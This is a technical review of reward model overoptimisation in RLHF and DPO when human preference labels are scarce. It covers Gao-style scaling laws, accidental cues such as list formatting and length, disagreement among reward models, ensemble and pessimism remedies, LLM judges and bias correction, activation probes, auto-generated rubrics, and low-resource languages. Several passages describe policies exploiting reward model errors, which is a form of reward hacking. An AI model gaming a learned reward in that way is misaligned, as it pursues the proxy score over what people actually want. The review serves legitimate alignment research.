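Gao's group made the first systematic measurement in 2022, with a gold model of 6 billion parameters as the simulated rater. They optimised against reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on up to 90,000 comparisons. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

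α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors offset that rise. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The group chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at distance d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, quality returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning also covers much more distance for the same improvement, so the two methods need different KL limits.

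More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and a smaller gap between the learned reward and the gold reward. The researchers could not find a clean formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons, though they found one for reward model size.

### The threshold at 2,000 comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Gao's group trained some of the models for four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons to check whether too few training steps were the cause.

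| Training data | Loss on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, seen four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.655 |

Repetition produced only 7% of the improvement that 6,000 new comparisons did, and it did not change the gold reward after optimisation. The models lacked information about what the rater wanted.

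The threshold may be specific to those models, which were all from the GPT-3 family. The largest reward model was smaller than many that people now run on a single graphics card. Larger models did not cross the threshold much earlier, though the researchers mention that some of their unpublished results contradict this. A network that initially encodes more about what makes an answer good should need fewer comparisons before its scores reflect that information.

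### The square root of a logarithm

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) supplied the missing formula for the number of comparisons in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a policy that may move a KL divergence of K from its start, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

so whichever of the two is smaller limits the result.

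They derive this from a simplified model. Imagine a large pool of possible answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool suitable. Raters compare M pairs before anyone knows the prompt, and the policy then picks a suitable answer. Its average gain over a policy that ignores rewards is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

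The number of comparisons limits the reward a policy can reach. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data provide no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is only average. At best, the policy finds the highest reward among those 2pM answers. The highest of N draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, because extreme values quickly become rare.

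The limit set by K comes from an inequality that bounds how much a shift in probabilities can raise an average. For every positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

A policy can come close to this ceiling if raters compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking of those answers. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable answer, as far as K allows. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so the gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2 when the budgets are large. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model instead of always choosing the better answer, ranking answers by their share of wins works almost as well, because each answer is compared with so many others that mistakes average out.

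### The test from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. It judged 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They trained smaller reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each smaller model then picked the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192. They recorded the highest gold reward, which is the score from the 70-billion-parameter model, that each smaller model's picks reached at any n.

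They also tried an idealised form of reinforcement learning. They weighted each of the 8,192 answers in proportion to e raised to a multiple of its score and calculated the weighted average gold reward, without training a policy.

The table shows how well four kinds of curve fitted the results, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the rows with noise, the rater chose at random according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

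| Reward model and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, best-of-n, with noise | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, best-of-n, with noise | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, reweighted answers | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Returns diminish quickly under both logarithmic curves. The one with the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger models without noise, but for the smallest model the difference could be chance.

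Most of the flipped labels were on close pairs, where a wrong label matters less. If they had been spread evenly over all pairs, it would take about nine labels to match one accurate label, based on the multiplier for random mistakes. The curve kept its shape, though the data fit it less closely.

The good fit for the smallest model also casts doubt on a sharp threshold at 2,000. About three of the ten budgets used in the fit are 2,000 or less, and if these had all produced almost no gain, the fit would probably have been visibly worse.

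### What the law implies for a small project

The table applies the formula to four budgets. The last two columns assume that one compared answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt (p = 0.01) and set K to log(pM), the theory's recommended value.

| Comparisons | √(log M) | Added by the last tenfold increase | Recommended KL divergence | Best-of-n with that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
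| 1,000 | 2.63 | – | 2.3 | n = 26 |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.41 | 4.6 | n = 270 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 0.36 | 6.9 | n = 2,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.32 | 9.2 | n = 27,000 |

A comparison added between 10,000 and 100,000 contributes, on average, about an eleventh as much as one added between 1,000 and 10,000. Doubling the value in the second column from its level at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion (1,000⁴) comparisons.

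Small projects can get much of the available gain from the first few thousand comparisons, but they can't optimise as hard. In this example, n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a team with 1,000 comparisons that copies the settings of a team with 100,000 would search a hundred times too many answers. In the simplified model the extra search neither helps nor hurts, because the policy has an estimate of its own uncertainty. An ordinary reward model has no such estimate, so the extra search can make the answers worse. The theory doesn't specify the constants and nobody knows p in practice, so these values of n only illustrate the trend.

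The experiment has other limits. A simulated rater made every choice, and no policy went through reinforcement learning. The researchers fixed the pairs in advance, so the law may not hold for projects that choose comparisons as they go or collect them online. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the curve partly reflects the greater variety of prompts. They used the gold reward to find the best n for each reward model, but a real project can't measure that reward without collecting more judgments.

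### Prompts and answers that nobody compared

The fraction p is a crude measure of coverage. If only one compared answer in a thousand is relevant to a new kind of request, 10,000 comparisons give the reward model about 10 or 20 relevant answers.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage with a coefficient that compares how often a policy gives each answer with how often that answer appears in the data. For a policy that always gives the same answer, the coefficient is 1 divided by that answer's share of the data. If the ideal answer makes up 1% of the data, a policy that always gives it has a coefficient of 100, and guaranteeing a given result takes 100 times as many comparisons as it would if every compared answer were ideal.

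A cautious method's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the desired policy, whereas ordinary DPO's depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. A single kind of answer that nobody compared can spoil DPO's result, even if a good policy would never give that answer, because DPO may wrongly rate it as excellent.

A reward model can fail badly on tasks far from its training data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a chat reward model from the OpenAssistant project to pick among a small language model's answers to problems with a known correct answer. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%. The reward model had learned to give higher scores for some feature that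 was more common in wrong answers to these tasks.

### Cues that mean nothing

Small datasets also contain accidental patterns. Suppose answers differ in 1,000 independent ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as whether they open with a question. In 500 comparisons, answers with the feature that happened to win most often would win about 57% of the time by chance. In 50,000 comparisons, the highest win rate would be only 50.7%. A reward model trained on the smaller set is therefore more likely to reward a meaningless feature, and a policy can then produce that feature in every answer.

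Larger sets don't prevent this entirely. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on about 22,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness. About 8% of the answers were lists, with roughly equal shares among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On Reddit summaries, where raters had preferred slightly longer texts with slightly more copying, the trained policy's summaries were twice as long, and so were their longest copied sequences. When the same group rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because this avoided numerical errors.

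### The same judgments, different reward models

For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models on identical data. The models differed only in random choices, such as their starting weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers trained five reward models from each of five versions of the underlying language model.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons of the usual kind. The largest ones predicted the preferred chat answer 69.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models built on different versions of the underlying model each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, and the answers that one reward model scored highest got much lower scores from the others.

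The judgments evidently did not determine how to score unusual answers, so the scores depended on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found the same effect in every application it tested. Models with equal test scores behaved differently on harder tests depending on the random seed. A small project that trains one reward model and checks its accuracy may therefore be lucky or unlucky without anyone knowing. Training a second model on the same judgments takes only computing time and shows where the two disagree.

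### DPO on a few hundred pairs

DPO has no separate reward model, but it overfits in a way similar to overoptimisation. When each pair has one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, so nothing in the data limits the gap. With a β of 0.1, raising the predicted preference from 50% to 95% means multiplying the odds of the winner against the loser by about six trillion. Because the loss depends only on this ratio, training can make both answers less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor, and shift probability to text that no rater has seen.

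Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, training models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs reached their best quality within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately and relied most on length. Correcting for length did not stop the decline.

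IPO, a variant of DPO, aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, and Rafailov and colleagues found it less prone to the problem. But it doesn't always help. *POPri* (2025), which uses DPO to generate synthetic training text, reports that switching to IPO did not stop the overfitting and gave worse results.

Experiments with a few hundred preference pairs have produced small gains at best. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model first learned to write sonnets by imitation, and DPO on 97 pairs then raised its score for similarity to real sonnets by only 0.19 points, from about 41.8. In another run, with 325 pairs but only 65 different prompts, the model performed best before DPO began.

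*BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) describes a system that detects polarising posts. A program built the training pairs from the model's own outputs.

| Training | F1 score | Polarising posts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.780 | 158 | 137 |
| Plus DPO on 330 filtered pairs | 0.789 | 132 | 155 |
| Plus DPO on all 721 pairs | 0.764 | 64 | 274 |

Missed posts and false alarms both lower the F1 score. With all 721 pairs, the model missed far fewer posts, mainly because it flagged more of them. The smaller set had been filtered to remove duplicates and pairs of very unequal length, so filtering may explain the difference better than size. Both studies used small models and pairs that nobody had judged by hand. The next section covers methods that work with fewer than 500 labels.

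### Stopping in time

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. Gao found that a KL penalty works like stopping early, which suggests that either method will do. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the usual training statistics are poor guides. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a DPO model's loss or accuracy on comparisons and the quality of its summaries. When Barla and colleagues stopped DPO at the lowest loss on held-out data, they got a worse model than the best one from the same run.

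Somebody therefore has to judge outputs from different stages of training. By Lee's rule of thumb, a project with 1,000 judgments in total could use them all without showing that one version beats another 55% of the time. The project can detect a collapse in quality but can't find the exact peak. It could compare a lightly trained version with the starting model and continue only if the improvement is large.

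### Averaging and caution

An ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same judgments, gives some protection against overoptimization without more labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models and tried three ways of combining their scores. Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 2, while four give answer B a score of 4 and the fifth gives it −2. Averaging the scores favors B, 2.8 to 2, but using each answer's lowest score favors A.

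| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.8 | B |
| Lowest score | 2 | −2 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | −0.08 | A |

The last two rules are pessimistic because they lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. With 46,000 comparisons from a simulated rater, a quarter of them deliberately mislabelled, all three rules improved best-of-n by up to about 75% over a single reward model, but the mean still overoptimised. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to avoid overoptimisation. A penalty alone had to be twenty times as strong, which reduced quality considerably.

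Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over the possible rewards of an answer and β is the strength of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean, a β near 0 gives the lowest score, and values in between give approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The less a penalty holds the policy back, the more cautious the reward should be.

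Ensembles helped less with human judgments. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n, Eisenstein and colleagues measured win rates over the starting policy of 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for five built on the same language model, and 90% for five built on different ones. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries. The lists and the doubled summary length appeared with ensembles too, since all five models shared those errors. Coste's group may have missed such errors because their gold model could share them. Another design uses less compute by giving one network several scoring heads, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three heads did about as well as three full models.

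Barla's group applied the same idea to DPO. They split the comparisons into two or three parts, trained a policy on each, and favoured answers that were likely under all the policies. Quality then rose and levelled off instead of falling. Using more parts made two of the models worse, because each policy saw less data. This is a serious drawback for a small project, since splitting 1,000 comparisons three ways leaves 333 for each policy. Coste's group gave every member of the ensemble all the data for this reason.

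Penalizing unusual answers can also be done without an ensemble. Yu and colleagues train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they use the size of its error as a penalty on the score. Training the second network requires prompts and generated answers but no human judgments. On grade-school mathematics, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% when choosing from 512 answers.

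On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers from 1.7% to 11.0%. Picking the most typical answer, without using the reward model, gave 22.1%.

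## Replacing human judgments with a model's own knowledge

A project can use fewer human judgments if a model already represents the quality people care about, because the judgments then only have to identify that quality, not teach it. Similarly, a new employee who knows what a concise report looks like needs only a few examples to see that the boss prefers concise ones.

Suppose a model can score answers by 1,000 unrelated criteria. Conciseness predicts 70% of people's choices, and each of the others predicts 50%. A program that picks the criterion that has predicted the most choices will pick conciseness at least 95% of the time after about 230 comparisons. With a million criteria it needs about 390, because the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of criteria. Both figures are far below the 2,000 comparisons at which Gao's reward models began to learn.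 But if none of the criteria matches what people want, the program will pick a wrong one however many comparisons it gets.

### Asking a language model

The most direct way to use a model's knowledge is to ask it which answer is better. An LLM judge's labels cost very little, but how often they agree with existing labels depends on who made those labels. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, had models of several sizes relabel three datasets. Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters agreed with 90% of the AI-made labels in Nectar and 71% of those in UltraFeedback. It agreed with 47% of the human labels in Anthropic's chat data, slightly worse than guessing. The two smallest models did no better than guessing on any of the three datasets.

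AI judges also have systematic biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they favour longer answers, the answer they see first, and answers from models like themselves. Collecting more labels from the same judge does not remove these biases.

### Correcting a judge with a human sample

Xia's group measure the judge's bias on pairs that people have also labelled. The judge labels N pairs alone. People label a smaller set of n pairs, and the judge labels those too. Training then minimises

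$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L^{\text{judge}}_{N} - \left(L^{\text{judge}}_{n} - L^{\text{human}}_{n}\right)$$

where each L is the average DPO loss on that set with those labels. The same subtraction works for simpler quantities. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 50,000 pairs. In 500 other pairs it picks the longer answer 72% of the time, while people pick it 60% of the time. The judge leans 12 points too far, so the corrected figure for the large set is 58%.

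The more often the judge agrees with people, the fewer human labels the correction needs. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that there is a limit to the saving. However many AI labels a project adds, the variance of an unbiased correction can't fall below

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

where σ²/n is the variance with n human labels and no judge, and ρ is the correlation between what the judge's labels and people's labels would teach the model. For a question on which people split evenly, and a judge that errs equally in both directions, the formula gives these savings:

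| How often the judge agrees with people | Human labels still needed, relative to having no judge |
|---|---|
| 63% | 93% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |

A judge that agrees with people 63% of the time, as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers, saves almost nothing.

Frankel and colleagues get below this limit by correcting only part of the bias. If B is the size of the judge's bias, the best fraction to correct is

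$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + \sigma^2(1-\rho^2)/n}$$

When the bias is no larger than the noise in measuring it, a is at most one half, and the expected squared error is at most half the limit. With more human labels, the noise shrinks, a approaches 1, and the method corrects nearly all of the bias. But nobody knows B in advance, and a small human sample gives only a rough estimate of it. The method did better than earlier corrections in the group's experiments. The largest DPO experiment used AI labels from UltraFeedback in place of human labels.

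Xia and colleagues tested their correction by flipping 40% of the labels in several datasets and then restoring the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. On film reviews, the corrected method beat the starting model 93% of the time, compared with 84% for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and 96% for DPO on all the true labels. But the method is meant to remove systematic bias, and random flips add only noise. By Frankel's formula, a judge that is right only 60% of the time should also save just 4% of the human labels. The correct fifth may therefore account for most of the improvement, and neither baseline was trained on that fifth alone.

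For image generators, *DeDPO* (2026) reports that corrected AI labels did as well as fully human-labelled training, or better.

### Sending people the hard pairs

An LLM judge makes more mistakes on some pairs than others, so a project could accept its verdicts on the easy pairs and pay people to judge the hard ones. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, suggests using split votes to identify the hard pairs. LLM judges cast three votes on each pair, and four people checked 50 unanimous pairs and 50 that had split two to one. Where the people reached a consensus, the judges' label matched it for 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones.

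By the formula for random mistakes, a unanimous label is worth 0.30 of a perfect one and a split label only 0.025. Human labels would therefore add most on the split pairs, though people agreed with each other less on those pairs, so their labels would be worth less there too. The researchers discarded the split pairs, so the study doesn't show what human labels on them would have added.

Anyone who splits the work this way needs to know when the judge is uncertain. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses one group of questions to set its thresholds for accepting or escalating a verdict, then tests them on 1,610 pairs from other questions. Its judges see every pair in both orders, because a verdict that changes with the order is an easily detected sign of uncertainty.

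Dong and colleagues treat the choice of label for each item as a budgeting problem. Each item has a probability of getting a true answer from a person, a cheaper human comparison, or no human label. A program sets these probabilities, based on the item and the AI's guesses about it, to make the final estimate as precise as the budget allows. The method did much better than simpler allocations at estimating how hedging relates to politeness in online requests. It hasn't yet been used to learn a reward.

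The judge's confidence can also determine how much each label counts in training. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) trained a small model of 125 or 500 million parameters on 30% of a dataset's human labels and had it label the rest. A pair got a weight of 0.9 in DPO if the small model was 95% confident in its choice, and 0.2 if it was 60% confident. Larger models trained on these weighted labels did better than models trained on people's labels for the same pairs, possibly because the small model averaged out individual raters' mistakes.

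The method still worked with 20% of the human labels, but in Anthropic's data that is 34,000 pairs, more than a small project could collect. Each result also comes from a single run evaluated by a reward model.

### Rubrics drawn from 70 comparisons

A model can also put the reasons behind people's choices into words. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe a method called Auto-Rubric that turns comparisons into a rubric without training any network. It works through the comparisons in batches of ten:

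1. A language model sees a prompt, two answers and the recorded choice, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice.
2. The model judges the pair again using those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises them and tries again, up to ten times.
3. A program pools the new criteria with those it has kept so far and selects a varied set.
4. When two batches in a row add almost nothing, the loop stops and the model sorts the surviving criteria under five headings.

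For the third step, the program turns each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives a set of m criteria the score

$$\tfrac12 \log\det\left(I + \frac{4}{m}E^{\top}E\right)$$

where the columns of E are those lists. If every list has length 1, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding a second with the same meaning leaves the score at 0.80, while adding an unrelated one raises it to 1.10. In a larger set, a duplicate lowers the score.

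On HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of human comparisons, the loop stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria. The five headings were factual accuracy, following instructions, clarity, full coverage, and staying true to the story or context. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of how well judges pick the better answer.

| Judge | No rubric | Existing hand-written prompt | Rubric from human comparisons | Rubric from GPT-4's comparisons |
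|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 82.3% | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 82.9% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 77.9% | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

The rubric added 2.5 to 4 points over the same judge without one. The gain varied much more on individual tests. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B improved from 74.4% to 80.9%, Llama-3.1-8B from 43.8% to 45.4%, and Claude from 86.7% to 86.9%. With Qwen3-32B, the hand-written prompt, which used none of the comparisons, did slightly better there than the learned rubric.

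Much of the rubric's content probably came from what the model already knew. The rubric's headings are standards most people would name without seeing any data. Five runs with different comparisons gave nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below 0.4 points, and GPT-4's comparisons worked almost as well as people's. The comparisons seem to have indicated which of the judge's existing standards to apply.

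Rubrics can also improve training. Xie and colleagues had a rubric-guided judge label answers to real users' prompts, then used the labeled answers to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test of chat ability, the model's win rate was 54.2%, compared with 55.1% for one trained with a Skywork reward model. After a correction for style, including length, the rubric-trained model's win rate was 57.0% and the other's was 50.3%.

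Human comparisons mattered more in a version of the method for images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) found that rubrics made three judges 1.7–6.3 points more accurate. The paper argues that the judges already had the knowledge and lacked only a stable way to apply it. Its measurements of position bias complicate that claim. Swapping the order of two images changed the judges' results by 30–35 points. Rubrics that the judges wrote without human examples reduced that effect only to 28–32 points, while rubrics based on a few human comparisons reduced it to about 10.

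### Probes trained on 500 comparisons

A model may represent a quality that it can't report when asked. As a network reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, which a program fits to predict something about the text. Galatolo and Beloucif use one to multiply a small set of labels:

1. The network reads each answer in up to 500 labelled pairs, and a program records the activations at the last token, from layers near the middle.
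2. The program fits a probe to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The network itself does not change.
3. The probe scores both answers in each of about 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and the higher score wins.
4. DPO or a similar method trains the model on these new labels.

Fitting the probe takes less than a minute on one graphics card. The table shows how often three methods, all using Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters, matched the original labels.

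| Dataset | Asking the model | Probe, 500 labels | Fine-tuned classifier, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic chat data | 49.6% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.2% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Nectar | 49.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |

Across three model families, probes on networks without preference training reached 58% to 62% accuracy on Anthropic's data, 60% to 63% on UltraFeedback and 75% to 79% on Nectar. Galatolo and Beloucif call the result on Anthropic's data close to the ceiling, since its raters agree only about 63% of the time. But if those raters err equally often, a perfect predictor would match one of them about 75% of the time.

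In the equal-budget test, one model was trained with DPO directly on 500 of Anthropic's human labels. The other was trained on the 50,000 labels produced by a probe trained on the same 500. An LLM judge compared their answers.

| Model | Probe version wins | Direct version wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 47.0% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41.2% | 30.2% | 28.5% |
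| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 33.8% | 30.4% | 35.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38.0% | 37.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 27.6% | 30.4% | 42.0% |

With 500 test prompts per model, only the first two gaps are clearly larger than chance. The probe version still did better for four of the five models when the direct version had 1,000 human labels, but it did worse for all five when the direct version had 2,500. With 500 labels, the probe version therefore performed about as well as the direct version with roughly 1,000 to 2,500.

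The multiplier for random mistakes gives about the same result. A label that matches people's 60% of the time is worth 0.04 of a human label, so 50,000 of them are worth about 2,000. The results may agree partly by luck, because a probe's mistakes come from applying the same flawed rule to every pair and so aren't random.

The paper's larger claim is that 500 labels remain competitive with 50 to 100 times as many. But across three training methods (DPO, CPO and KTO), the model trained on the original labels won more often than the probe version in 44 of 45 runs. The probe version mostly beat the untrained starting model and models trained on random labels, which is a much easier test.

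The exception was IPO, where the model trained on probe labels sometimes beat the model trained on 50,000 original labels, once by 85% to 14%. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on probe labels lost to those trained on random labels in all ten runs, so a win over the original labels is weak evidence that the probe's labels are good.

Nearly all these results depend on one LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 14B. Qwen 3 of the same size agreed with the human labels in Anthropic's data no better than chance, so Qwen 2.5's judgments on that data are doubtful. Four people also judged 250 pairs, about 40 for each of six comparisons. They agreed with the LLM judge in three comparisons, split evenly in one, and disagreed with it in the two that involved IPO. In those two, the LLM judge preferred the other model, but people preferred the probe version, including by 76% to 19% over the model with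 50,000 original labels.

### Labels that the small budgets leave out

Xie and colleagues compare their 70 preference pairs with the 26 million used to train a Skywork reward model, a ratio of about 370,000 to 1. But Skywork's annotators made only about 100,000 judgments, so the ratio of human judgments is closer to 1,400 to 1.

Both systems also start from Qwen3-8B, a chat model with its own preference training, and neither count includes the human judgments used in that training. Without any of the 70 pairs, the judge already scored 81.8% on the four tests, about the same as the Skywork model's 82.0%. Adding the pairs raised its score by 2.8 points.

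A developer estimating the cost of the next project can reasonably leave out judgments that someone else has already paid for. Any estimate of how many human judgments a good reward takes should include them, but companies rarely publish the number.

Probes can depend less on human judgments from earlier training, because they also work on networks trained only on ordinary text. But Galatolo and Beloucif's budget of 500 labels excludes another 500 examples they used to choose the learning rate.

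### Borrowed preferences

The main objection to these methods is that a model's judgments of answers reflect the preferences of the people whose ratings it was trained on. This does little harm if a project's users share those preferences, but otherwise the new system will be trained towards what the raters wanted instead of what its users want.

A human sample can correct this if the people in it belong to the group that the system will serve. But a judge saves fewer human labels when it agrees less with the group, so these methods save the fewest labels for people whose preferences the judge has learned least about. With rubrics, members of the group can read the criteria and remove the ones they reject, though it is harder for them to notice when a criterion is missing.

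Galatolo and Beloucif looked for the problem in the network's activations, using PRISM's judgments from people in many countries. In a pretrained Llama model, the average activations for preferred and rejected answers differed clearly. The gap was much smaller in the version with alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers its raters prefer. On the standard datasets, the same kind of training had widened the gap. They conclude that aligned models make poor judges for people outside the mainstream.

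The evidence for this is mostly plots of where the averages lie, and the distance between them doesn't reliably predict what a probe can learn. On the standard datasets, alignment training moved the averages up to 40% further apart but usually changed the probe's accuracy by less than 3 points. Eldagla's group also found that PRISM participants' individual rewards predicted their choices no better than other people's rewards did, so it isn't clear how distinctive the preferences in PRISM are.

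Galatolo and Beloucif also tried their method on one group, PRISM participants in Africa aged 18 to 24. They trained a probe on 500 of the group's labels and used it to relabel all of PRISM's roughly 27,000 pairs. In six of eight runs, a model trained on the new labels gave answers closer to the group's preferred answers, by up to 29%, than a model trained on all the group's own labels. Nobody from the group judged the new answers. A program measured how similar the texts were, because an LLM judge's own preferences would have affected the scores.

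## Specialist subjects and low-resource languages

Projects run short of human judgments for different reasons, and the reason affects what can replace those judgments. In medicine and law, qualified people exist but their time is expensive. Three general practitioners annotated *Med-RewardBench* (2025), which tests how well reward models judge medical answers. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* cost about 16 dollars per comparison.

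Low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few datasets, may also lack prompts and a capable model to start from. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 15 annotators compare chatbot answers in seven languages, including Yoruba, Urdu and Hindi. Outside English, they used only 20 prompts, which they translated by hand. Each comparison cost about 5 dollars and took 12 minutes, partly because annotators also explained their verdicts on five criteria. The 2,205 comparisons therefore took about 440 hours and cost about 11,000 dollars, not counting the time spent checking them.

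The choice of starting model can matter as much as the labels. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) adapted models to Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia written in Cyrillic. Some models split a Bashkir word into about three tokens on average and others into nearly eight, and a higher count makes the language harder to process. Native speakers gave text from a model built for Russian an average score of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for a similar-sized model from Mistral.

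A community whose norms differ from the majority's may lack human judgments even if it speaks English and uses the best models. Only its members can say which answers suit them, so neither translation nor more general raters would solve the problem.

### Reward models in other languages

Reward models do well on translated tests. M-RewardBench contains English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, along with professional translations into 22 other languages. The best model in *mR3* (2025), with 14 billion parameters, averaged 85% on four preference tests, including M-RewardBench. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters beat M-RewardBench's original baselines.

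*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tested transfer from English more directly. The researchers took the reward implied by a DPO model trained on English and used it to choose between answers in languages such as Spanish, Russian and German. This reward was more accurate on average than a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena's multilingual votes. Translating the answers into English before scoring them gave unreliable rewards. However, the researchers measured accuracy against GPT-4o's judgments, on only 100 pairs per language.

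A translated test measures whether a model still recognises the answer that was better in English, not what speakers of the other language want. Preference data are so scarce for Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of India, that *Relic* (2025) translated three English datasets, including Anthropic's and WebGPT's. It also gives the reward model labelled examples from languages with more data, such as Hindi and Bengali. This may teach the model to read Santali answers, but the preferences still come from the people who judged the English ones.

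Checking only which of two answers a reward model scores higher also hides bias between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave reward models the same content in 23 languages and found that languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. One Skywork model picked the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But when the researchers accepted every answer that scored above a single cutoff, they accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

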